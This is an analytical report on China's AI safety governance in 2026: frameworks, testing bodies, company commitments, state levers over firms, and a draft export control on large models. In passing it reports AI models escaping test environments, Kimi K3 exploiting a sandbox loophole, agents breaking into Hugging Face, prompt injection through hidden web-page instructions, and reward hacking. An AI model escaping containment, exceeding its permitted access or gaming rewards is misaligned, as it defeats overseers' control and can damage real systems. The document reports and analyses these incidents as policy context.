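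An appendix on agents sets out how a company should manage them. The South Korean news site OhmyNews compares the scheme to personnel management: each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its high-risk actions, and the company cancels its credentials when it retires the agent. The site also points out that the Chinese list of risks is much broader than the American debate. It includes threats to ideological security, damage to cultural diversity and foreign export controls, which TC260 treats as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. A list this broad gives a company little help in deciding which danger to spend money on first.

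#### From guidance to rules

A company that ignores the framework breaks no law. In the television interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said companies might follow it anyway because regulators can use it to judge a company and customers may trust one that complies.

The framework can also lead to firmer rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, thought version 2.0 might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. This is happening for agents. In May 2026 CAC, together with the economic planning agency and the industry ministry, issued a policy that requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the policy, users should know what an agent decides on its own and keep the final decision. China has also begun to draft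 a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world.

In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group for AI safety standards, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the group's first meeting, he called on it to anticipate frontier risks. The priorities TC260 published a few days later, as reported by AI Safety in China, included agent safety, safeguards and the grading of AI applications, but not biological weapons.

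Officials acknowledge that testing lags behind the guidance. Wang Zhiwei of CAC's data and technology support centre said China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for back doors in open-source components and for the strength of safeguards. Another official described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The filing procedure already combines self-assessment with official review, so such checks would add something only if they covered dangerous capabilities.

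Two groups of legal scholars want to go further. One, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes that an AI law should require developers to monitor and assess their models for "extreme safety risks", including loss of control. The other, at the China University of Political Science and Law, wants safety standards, early warnings and emergency procedures for the same kinds of risk. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University have proposed a permanent centre to assess open models and place each in one of three tiers, based on its capability and how widely it could spread. They did not think open models urgently needed regulation yet, but warned that a jump in capability could quickly change that.

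### Hacking first, biology last

Cyberattacks get the most official attention, partly because Beijing sees itself as a likely victim. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Earlier in the year an agent program called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China, and the national cybersecurity response team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. The Ministry of State Security published its own guidance, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which got more than a million views on one social network.

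Loss of control has become a higher priority more recently. AI Safety in China reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control unlikely in the near term. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. By 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, was calling for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

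The evidence on biological weapons is thinner, and so far consists of warnings rather than rules like those for agents. The framework has mentioned these weapons since 2024, but China's arms control white paper of late 2025 dealt only with the combination of AI and chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said in a lecture that the threat from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse had risen from low to medium. According to AI Safety in China, CAC drew attention to the combination of AI and biology in September 2026.

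Beijing does not see any of these dangers as a reason to slow AI development. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed coordinated restraint in September, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). A day after the framework came out, the ministry's spokesman called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because a country half a year behind the United States has an obvious reason to prefer better safeguards to a slowdown that might preserve the American lead.

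Some Chinese executives think their models are still too weak to raise the same problems. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "feel the risks" that worry American companies. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt him. Frontier Security, an American company, reported that Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. And a DeepSeek paper, co-written by founder Liang Wenfeng, warned that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

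### What companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed safety commitments. The organiser was an industry alliance under the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy that belongs to the industry ministry. The text closely follows the commitments that developers from several countries made in Seoul earlier that year, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

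In Seoul, Z.ai and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks defining what level of risk they would find intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. In 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the commitments, and described compliance elsewhere as patchy.

Chinese companies renewed the domestic commitments at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. Some companies signed for the first time, but DeepSeek reportedly did not sign. This was awkward for the organisers because DeepSeek was then the best-known Chinese developer abroad, but it does not show that the company had abandoned the promises it made in December. In February 2026, 13 companies signed another set of commitments, on agents.

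All of these promises are voluntary. A company can sign a promise to test for severe risks, choose an easy test and keep the results to itself. Outsiders can check whether it has kept its promise only if it publishes its thresholds and enough of its results to compare with them.

### CnAISDA

The July 2025 commitments came out under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). China launched it in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris, as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The word "association" is misleading because the Chinese name uses the word for "network". Its members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT.

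This structure let the government avoid choosing among institutions that all claim expertise in AI safety. It also gave CnAISDA well-known leaders, including former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner.

In 2025 it lacked an organisation behind them. AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, and that its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission had confirmed that the government backed it, but its exact relationship with the state was unclear. AI Safety in China also questioned whether it had a role inside China or any capacity to test models.

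CnAISDA is mainly a way for Chinese experts to talk to foreign ones. Many observers had expected a national institute that would test frontier models, after the Communist Party called in 2024 for an "AI safety supervision system". CnAISDA's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that could threaten human existence, but CnAISDA cannot make a Chinese company test for them. Geopolitechs expected even its diplomatic role to pass to the international AI organisation that China was then planning and has since launched in Shanghai.

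### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, sets thresholds of the kind CnAISDA called for. Version 2.0 has since replaced the original. The framework is probably the closest Chinese equivalent to the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The 2025 tests based on the framework covered seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, deception of the model's overseers, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Each area has a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, where the risk becomes intolerable. The developer's response should depend on which lines, if any, its model has crossed.

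| Zone | Position of the model | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Routine deployment, with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the two lines | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Above the red line | Suspension of development, deployment or both |

The framework is based on the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should improve as fast as capability. On a graph of safety against capability, a developer that follows this principle moves along a 45-degree line.

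In 2025 the two organisations tested recent Chinese and foreign models and found that none crossed a red line. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they changed people's opinions effectively. The testers could not rule out that most models also belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and they wanted more detailed work before drawing firmer conclusions. These results are more than a year old, and models have become much better at hacking since.

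The tests brought Chinese methods closer to Western ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, so foreign researchers could recognise much of the procedure. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also noticed the similarity in methods and choice of risks. AI Frontiers, however, considered Chinese evaluation work far less mature than American and British work.

The yellow zone is hard to reconcile with the Chinese business practice of publishing model weights, because a developer cannot control deployment once the weights are public. If most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, then on a strict reading of the framework, developers should not have released their weights. A company that publishes its weights would need to show that its safeguards still work after someone retrains the model.

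No company has to apply the framework, and a laboratory that depends on public money can't order Alibaba or Moonshot to suspend a release. Zhou's position at TC260 may matter more in the long run than the framework. His working group could turn some of the thresholds into national standards, which developers would have much better reasons to follow.

### How Concordia and CAICT test models

Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that tests Chinese and foreign models for risks of cyberattack, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Its Risk Index reflects both a model's capabilities and how well its safeguards work, so a weaker model with poor safeguards can score higher than a very capable one that reliably refuses dangerous requests.

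The platform's early findings, in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, showed that the highest risk index recorded rose in all four fields over the previous year, by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattack and 17% for chemical risks. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices throughout. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell, at least on cyberattack. Some Chinese developers therefore seemed to be improving their safeguards, though from a worse starting point.

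Concordia's results for the first quarter of 2026 showed that safeguards against misuse had improved, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Developers can reduce misuse by teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, but this does not stop an agent from taking a forbidden shortcut during a permitted task.

In July Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A new version of a test can raise scores by itself, so the increase does not show how much more dangerous the models became. The August results were still worse than those from May, and they appeared shortly after a month in which agents had broken out of their test environments.

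CAICT, the state academy, expanded its AI Safety Benchmark in February 2026. The original covered harmful content, attempts to bypass safeguards, and safety in applications. The new version adds deception, loss of control, model self-awareness, and misuse in dangerous fields. It also covers agents and the use of AI in industries such as energy, finance, and transport.

CAICT's published results cover much less than its plan. The 2025 results covered only hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and the security of coding models. The first 2026 results covered agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful text, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. A filing test based on a chatbot's answers could easily miss that weakness.

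CAICT also does not name the models in its results. A developer can learn from its own score without public embarrassment, which may encourage companies to take part. But customers cannot use the results to avoid an unsafe model, and outsiders cannot tell whether companies that signed the commitments did better than those that did not. The tests planned for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and CAICT had given no date for tests of all the severe risks.

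### Safety measures in the 2026 models

Several companies changed how they build or release models in the second half of 2026. Some of these changes could protect more than others, and most of the public evidence for them comes from the companies themselves.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and kept control of it until it published the weights. A developer that first gives access to a limited group can look for dangerous uses while it still controls every copy. The benefit depends on who those users are, what they test and whether the developer would delay publishing the weights if the results were bad. Moonshot also waits between launching a model and publishing its weights, but for commercial reasons, so a delay alone does not show that the purpose was safety.

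Moonshot left cyber data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. For an open-weight model, this makes more sense than training it to refuse, because users can train refusals away fairly easily, while restoring knowledge the model never acquired is harder. But K3.1 Pro was built by further training Kimi K3, so leaving cyber data out of the later stage would not remove what K3 had already learned, and K3's own weights are public. Many of the skills needed to find a software flaw are also ordinary programming skills, and K3.1 Pro scores well on those.

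Tencent also reduced the cyber capabilities of Hy4. Both companies made their cuts after the government proposed a ban on exporting offensive cyber tools, so they may have been motivated more by the expected rule than by concern about the danger. Their motive matters less to the public than how much safer the models are. To find that out, independent testers would have to compare the models with their predecessors and try to restore the lost abilities.

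AI Safety in China reported in October that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. ByteDance may be better placed than Moonshot to use one, because it keeps its main models on its own servers and can correct or withdraw them after launch. The department's usefulness depends on whether it can delay a launch that Doubao's managers want, which the announcement does not show. DeepSeek has described ways to reduce reward hacking, in which an agent collects the reward in training without doing the task properly. This work is closer to the problem of loss of control than anything in the filing test.

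Outside testers have checked how models behave more than the measures their developers take. Concordia publishes its own comparisons of Chinese and foreign models, and foreign researchers found Kimi K3's escape. But an outsider would need to see internal records to confirm the claims about staged access, missing training data and a new department.

### Is it only for show?

The unfulfilled Seoul promises are the best evidence for the charge that Chinese safety work is mostly diplomacy. CnAISDA also supports the charge, since its experts travel and speak but no one on its own staff tests models. Appearing responsible also helps China argue for a larger role in governing AI, and a framework without penalties demands little of its companies.

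Much of the detailed evidence on the other side comes from one organisation, Concordia AI, which helped to write the Shanghai framework, runs the monitoring platform and publishes the AI Safety in China newsletter. It therefore has an interest in making the work it describes look important. But it has also published unwelcome findings, such as the stagnation in loss-of-control safety and the narrow range of CAICT's results, which makes its account more credible.

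The evidence of change is strongest for agents and cyberattack. Within two years, TC260 moved from discussing a hypothetical self-aware machine to addressing specific failures, and the government is turning part of the committee's guidance into a mandatory standard. Moonshot and Tencent accepted limits on abilities that some customers would pay for. Beijing is protecting itself, since an escaped agent or a cheap hacking tool could damage Chinese networks as easily as American ones. That gives officials a reason to enforce the rules even without foreign scrutiny.

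There is much less evidence against the charge when it comes to biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control entirely. Chinese officials have warned about these risks and the country has competent testers, but companies are not required to run the tests, and there is no published test result at which they would have to stop.

Chinese experts are now asking for more than this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for China's World Internet Conference, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a model down. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, MiniMax and CAICT, although the report does not represent their employers' positions. The report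 found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it studied had stable arrangements for reporting incidents, so China's gaps are not unusual.

The difference from the United States is clearest in what individual companies publish. Worldwide, at least 12 AI companies had a frontier safety framework by late 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published theirs. In China, the most complete such document comes from a state laboratory, while the companies with the strongest models have mostly signed collective promises.

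A published policy lets outsiders compare what a company did with what it had said it would do, though it does not prevent accidents. OpenAI had such a policy when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Moonshot could allow the same comparison by stating, before its next release, which test result would lead it to withhold the weights.

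## State control over ownership, staff, chips and model exports

No Chinese law yet requires a developer to withhold a dangerous model, but the Communist Party and the government have many ways to influence companies they do not own. They hold small stakes with special rights, invest through state funds, run party committees inside companies and can demand data. They also influence which chips companies buy, where researchers travel and who may acquire a start-up. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed requiring a licence to export the technology behind the largest models, which would give the state more direct control.

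The evidence for these powers is uneven. Laws and company registers are public, but most of what outsiders know about chip purchases and travel comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

### Small shares with a board seat

In April 2021 a state-controlled company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, now called Beijing Douyin Information Service. One of the buyer's owners is an internet investment fund that CAC helped set up. The stake let the buyer name one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it chose a CAC official. In January 2023 an entity linked to the same fund took 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, an Alibaba media subsidiary, and a new director joined that subsidiary's board.

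The holder of one of these 1% "golden shares" has a director who sees plans early and can object before the company acts, whereas an ordinary shareholder with 1% has almost no say. That director has only one vote and sits on the board of a subsidiary, not of the parent company. TikTok told American lawmakers that the Chinese subsidiary needed a state shareholder to get a news licence, which is plausible because the subsidiary runs news and video apps. TikTok also said that the share had no bearing on business abroad, which outsiders cannot check.

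There is no public record of a state director changing a decision about an AI model. The government also forced ByteDance to change course three years before the state bought a share in the company. In April 2018, regulators ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke-sharing app. ByteDance complied, and its founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. A golden share gives officials earlier information and a quieter way to object, but they could shut down Doubao without one.

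### State investment

State funds also buy larger stakes. A national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan started in January 2025. That March, funds owned by the city of Hangzhou invested more than 1 billion yuan in Z.ai, and state investors from Zhuhai and Chengdu followed within weeks. Such investors can ask a company to open a local office or work with local industry, and a start-up that expects to need more money has a reason to agree even if the contract does not require it.

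An article in Lawfare argues that scarce resources push Chinese companies to align with government priorities, and that tighter foreign export controls make them more dependent on the state. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to identify in any single decision. Z.ai took the cities' money and kept publishing weights and selling its models through Amazon. DeepSeek relied on a hedge fund in its early years, so state investors had less to offer it.

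Officials have also discussed restricting funding for AI start-ups, according to RANE's *China: Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report of 7 July. Limits on private funding would also affect companies in which the state has no shares.

### Party committees

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party branch in any company with at least three party members, and company law requires companies to support the branch's activities. ByteDance and Alibaba have party committees. In a private company, the committee has no formal power over business decisions. It organises political study, relays policy and gives officials a contact inside the company.

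A company party organisation's influence depends on what other jobs its members hold. ByteDance's party secretary was for years also its editor-in-chief, so the same person represented the party and supervised content. When ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised for the app Neihan Duanzi in 2018, he promised stronger party work as well as more reviewers. This is reasonable evidence that the party organisation mattered for censorship. There is no comparable public evidence about model releases, although conversations between a party secretary and a chief executive would rarely become public.

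### Duties to hand over data

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must give the police and state security agencies the data they need for national security or criminal investigations. The same law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission. Chinese officials point out that intelligence agencies must also act lawfully and respect individual rights, but no published court cases let outsiders judge how well these limits work.

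Where a model runs affects who can obtain a user's conversations. If somebody in Germany uses the Kimi app, Moonshot may hold the conversation on its servers and could have to hand it over. If a German company downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on its own machines, Moonshot never receives the conversation.

The case of Didi, a ride-hailing company, shows how far data law can change a private company's plans. Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021, and within days CAC opened a cybersecurity review and ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi left the New York exchange the following year, and CAC fined it about 8 billion yuan. No comparable case involving a frontier AI developer is public, and orders from intelligence agencies would probably be secret.

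### Which chips to buy

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for sale in China under American export rules. Two months later Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only domestic AI chips. The government has not published general rules on what private companies may buy, so a company may learn that an order is unwelcome only after placing it. The restrictions give Huawei and other domestic manufacturers customers they might otherwise have lost to Nvidia.

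According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek tried, but after repeated technical problems it returned to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. Officials also make exceptions to their preference for Chinese chips. In January 2026, Reuters reported that they had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

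Switching from Nvidia to domestic chips remains difficult. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that domestic products were quickly eroding Nvidia's software advantage. But he also said that it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's and that production was limited. At that ratio, replacing 10,000 Nvidia chips would take 40,000 from Huawei, plus the space and electricity to run them. Pressure to buy domestic chips can therefore slow the companies Beijing wants to see catch up with OpenAI.

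### Limits on travel

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, for fear that they might reveal confidential information or be detained. The Information, a technology news site, then reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Neither the authorities nor DeepSeek published a rule, so it is unclear how many people the limits affect or how many trips they have prevented.

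Travel limits keep valuable knowledge in China, but they also make it harder for Chinese researchers to discuss safety with foreign colleagues. At the July 2026 meetings with AI companies, which Cheung and Wang say included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of model technology as an offence under the National Security Law. If they did, an employee who shared training methods with a foreign colleague could risk prosecution as well as a dispute with their employer.

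### How Beijing reversed the sale of Manus

In March 2025 a Chinese start-up launched Manus, an AI agent built on other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen. The start-up raised money from an American investor, moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

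Beijing intervened when a Singapore company sold itself to an American one. The company's founders were Chinese and had developed its product in China. MOFCOM reviewed the deal first, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, then led a security review that resulted in the deal's reversal, according to ChinaTalk (2026). While the authorities were examining the sale, they stopped two of the founders from leaving China, the Financial Times reported in March 2026.

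Manus is the clearest case here of state power changing an AI company's fate. The government did not own the company, and the buyer was one of the richest companies in the world. Manus also had no frontier model of its own, so Beijing was evidently willing to protect engineering skill and a successful product as well as model weights.

The case also exposed a weakness in the rules, because officials had to use their investment powers to stop what they saw partly as a loss of technology. ChinaTalk thinks MOFCOM's October proposal would fix this. The proposal would count a foreign owner gaining control of technology in China as an export, so a founder could not avoid the rule by moving the company's legal home before selling it. A team that developed everything abroad from the start would be in a stronger position.

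### The export draft of 16 October 2026

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold its American business, according to The Straits Times. That gave the Chinese government a say in any sale that included TikTok's recommendation system.

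Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts 6 prohibited and 17 restricted entries in AI. The table groups the main entries, following the English summary in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Field | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AI that writes and alters malicious code well enough to attack critical systems | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks |
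| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", with exceptions |
| Agents | High-performance agents for defence, core government or critical infrastructure | Planning, tool use and cooperation between agents, above set thresholds |
| Detecting fakes | Systems for checking data that crosses China's borders, with at least 95% accuracy | Other detection systems, with at least 98% accuracy |
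| Large models | – | Weights, source code and other core technology of the leading models |
| Hardware | – | Design of certain AI and memory chips, and software for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
| Speech and language | – | Voice recognition and translation of Chinese and minority languages, above set thresholds |

Core data is information whose exposure could do especially serious harm to political security, the economy or social order. Important data is a broader, less sensitive category. A developer can use some of it without a licence if it makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, does not substantially improve research in the field it comes from and does not reappear in the model's answers. The developer must also take security measures. For a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 36 billion tokens, enough for a very large collection of technical documents. Data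 that anyone can legally obtain does not count.

A company could therefore need a licence for a model even if it never sent the data itself abroad. The exception for small amounts of data also doesn't exempt a model that the draft covers for another reason, such as its size.

The cyber entries cover one of the dangers TC260 has described, and an export ban is much firmer than TC260's guidance. None of the AI entries covers helping people make biological weapons. A separate biomedical entry would prohibit exports of techniques for giving pathogens new functions, but it would not cover a general chatbot merely because the chatbot explained such techniques.

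#### Three tests for a large model

The draft covers the core technology of a large model if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's ten best on a recognised measure when the company exports it.

Core technology includes a model's weights, important intermediate versions, source code, the model's design, and methods for making training or inference more efficient. A company might therefore need a licence to send a training method abroad, even without the model.

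The compute test matches the threshold in California's SB 53, which is about five times the largest estimated Chinese training run. No released Chinese model was known to meet it in October, according to ChinaTalk. The size test is much easier to meet, and four Chinese models had passed it by October, including ERNIE 5.0, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

The last of these, an Alibaba model with 2.4 trillion total and 95 billion active parameters, meets the size test however little Alibaba trained it. To meet the compute test, it would need:

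training tokens = 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.75 × 10¹⁴

This is about 175 trillion tokens, almost five times the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B-A22B. Training the larger model on 36 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. A test based on compute alone would miss the biggest Chinese models, because a mixture-of-experts design keeps the number of active parameters low.

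A developer could avoid the size test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, perhaps with little loss in capability. The ranking test might still apply to that model. It covers general performance, particular skills, safety, training efficiency and worldwide use, but the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

This makes the ranking test very broad. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is much smaller than Kimi K3, but in October it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. On 20 October, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software to make models run more efficiently, which supports V4.1 Flash. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asks whether the model's popularity could also bring DeepInfer under the rules. If the ministries accept OpenRouter's ranking, DeepInfer could count as core technology of a leading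 model.

#### Which exports would need a licence

MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology leaves China, so the same large model can face different rules depending on how a company offers it abroad.

| What the company does with a covered model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer | Export; needs a licence |
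| Runs it on the company's own servers abroad | Export; may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export; qualifies for an automatic licence |
| Uses technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

Foreign users of a model hosted in China receive its answers but not its weights. To run the model in Singapore, for example, a Chinese company has to copy the weights to a machine there, so the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) treats foreign deployment as an export. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that this would apply even if the company kept the intellectual property and ran the server itself. Because the company's control reduces the risk that somebody else will take the weights, the ministry would offer it an automatic licence.

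The draft offers open-source releases an automatic licence, and the controls no longer apply once the technology is public, even though publishing weights gives everyone a copy, including people the company would never accept as customers. MOFCOM defends this as support for international cooperation. It also avoids the absurd result of Moonshot needing a licence to send Kimi K3 to a company in Brazil that could download the same file itself.

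These exceptions could make some closed models harder to offer abroad than open ones. Once Z.ai has published a model's weights, Amazon can host it without a new Chinese licence. Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed and would need a licence to place its weights on servers abroad, even if the licence were automatic. A company with a closed model avoids the controls only if it serves foreign customers from China.

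MOFCOM describes automatic licensing as "即报即出", meaning roughly that a company can export as soon as it reports. The procedure does not yet exist for technology. According to Colville, China has used automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, and they usually take ten working days. Moonshot waited about twelve days between launching Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights, so a two-week delay would hardly change its schedule. A delay of several months could leave its models out of date before anyone could download them.

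#### The draft has not become law

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately, so since 16 October companies have had to register exports of any of the 40 technologies with MOFCOM in advance. The requirement applies when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or bring its owner under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add other cases. It also covers exports that were already under way. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

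ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a temporary registration system like this one. Exporters use the registration form to report who will receive the technology and how the recipients will use it. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. MOFCOM will learn from the answers how models leave China before it decides what to license.

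Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and by early December there was no sign that the ministries had adopted it. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, says the final scope is still to be settled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, also calls the changes a proposal. The new bans and licences are therefore not in force, though the registration duty is.

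On 30 November MOFCOM announced export controls on advanced humanoid robots and related technology, which take effect on 29 December (*China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns*, The Straits Times, 2026). These controls are separate from the draft on large models.

### Why Beijing has supported open weights

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish their models, and the government has its own reasons. Liang told investors that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which he thought put it two years behind. China benefits when developers abroad use their own chips to improve and adapt Chinese models. Cheung and Wang add that Chinese chipmakers can adjust their products to a model more easily when they have its weights, which helps them compete with Nvidia.

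Open weights also suit the Chinese government as a user. A ministry, bank or military unit can run a downloaded model on secret data without an internet connection, and no supplier can cut off its access. A closed model from a Chinese company would keep the data in China, but the company could still withdraw the service.

Free models may bring goodwill and influence abroad. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will also come to accept the accompanying technical standards and rules. This effect is unproven, and users can change an open model and ignore its developer's views on governance. The models are popular, though. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads for the first time in 2025.

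Xi Jinping spoke in favour of openness at the World AI Conference in July 2026, but Webster thinks that people who took this as a promise to keep releasing weights read too much into one line. In the same speech, Xi called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Chinese policy has long treated development and security as equally important. Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance them. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so he infers that it did not consider releasing them an unacceptable risk.

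He doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because someone running an uncensored model would still need to reach people through Chinese platforms, where companies verify users' identities and the state monitors posts. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change it. An engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang another reason for official calm: few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and the United States, which does, already has stronger ones. This argument is less reassuring when applied to criminals, who can rent computers or use a smaller model made from a large one.

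Several Chinese scholars want stricter rules for the most capable models. Huang Li proposes a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control in May, at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Developers would file basic open models with regulators, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would in principle not publish technology that bears on national security. In late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster explained this kind of system to a general audience.

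### The end of open releases, or a power to stop them?

Like Chen's proposal, the October draft leaves most AI free to export, requires licenses to export the largest models and bans the export of some of the most sensitive technology. People who expect open releases to end can cite this similarity, the July meetings between officials and companies, and the growth in model size. DeepSeek and Z.ai already have models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion. If MOFCOM keeps the threshold at 2 trillion, a rule that covered four models in October could soon cover most Chinese flagship models.

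Dangerous capabilities give Beijing another reason to restrict a model's release. Mark Witzke, a researcher of US-China technology policy, suggests in Shen (2026) that China may eventually decide, as the United States did with Anthropic's Mythos, that some models are too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. China's ban on tools for writing malicious code shows that its officials already accept this reasoning for some technology. A general model that became good enough at hacking might fall under the ban. It would then be ineligible for an automatic licence, which is available only for restricted technology.

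Events since October favour the other reading, that Beijing wants the power to stop releases but does not plan to use it now. On 22 October the same state broadcaster's account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The account did not name the releases, and state media had an interest in calming the industry. Moonshot's publication of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November is stronger evidence, because anyone can download the model. A government set on ending open releases would be unlikely to allow the release of the largest Chinese open model while its draft was under discussion.

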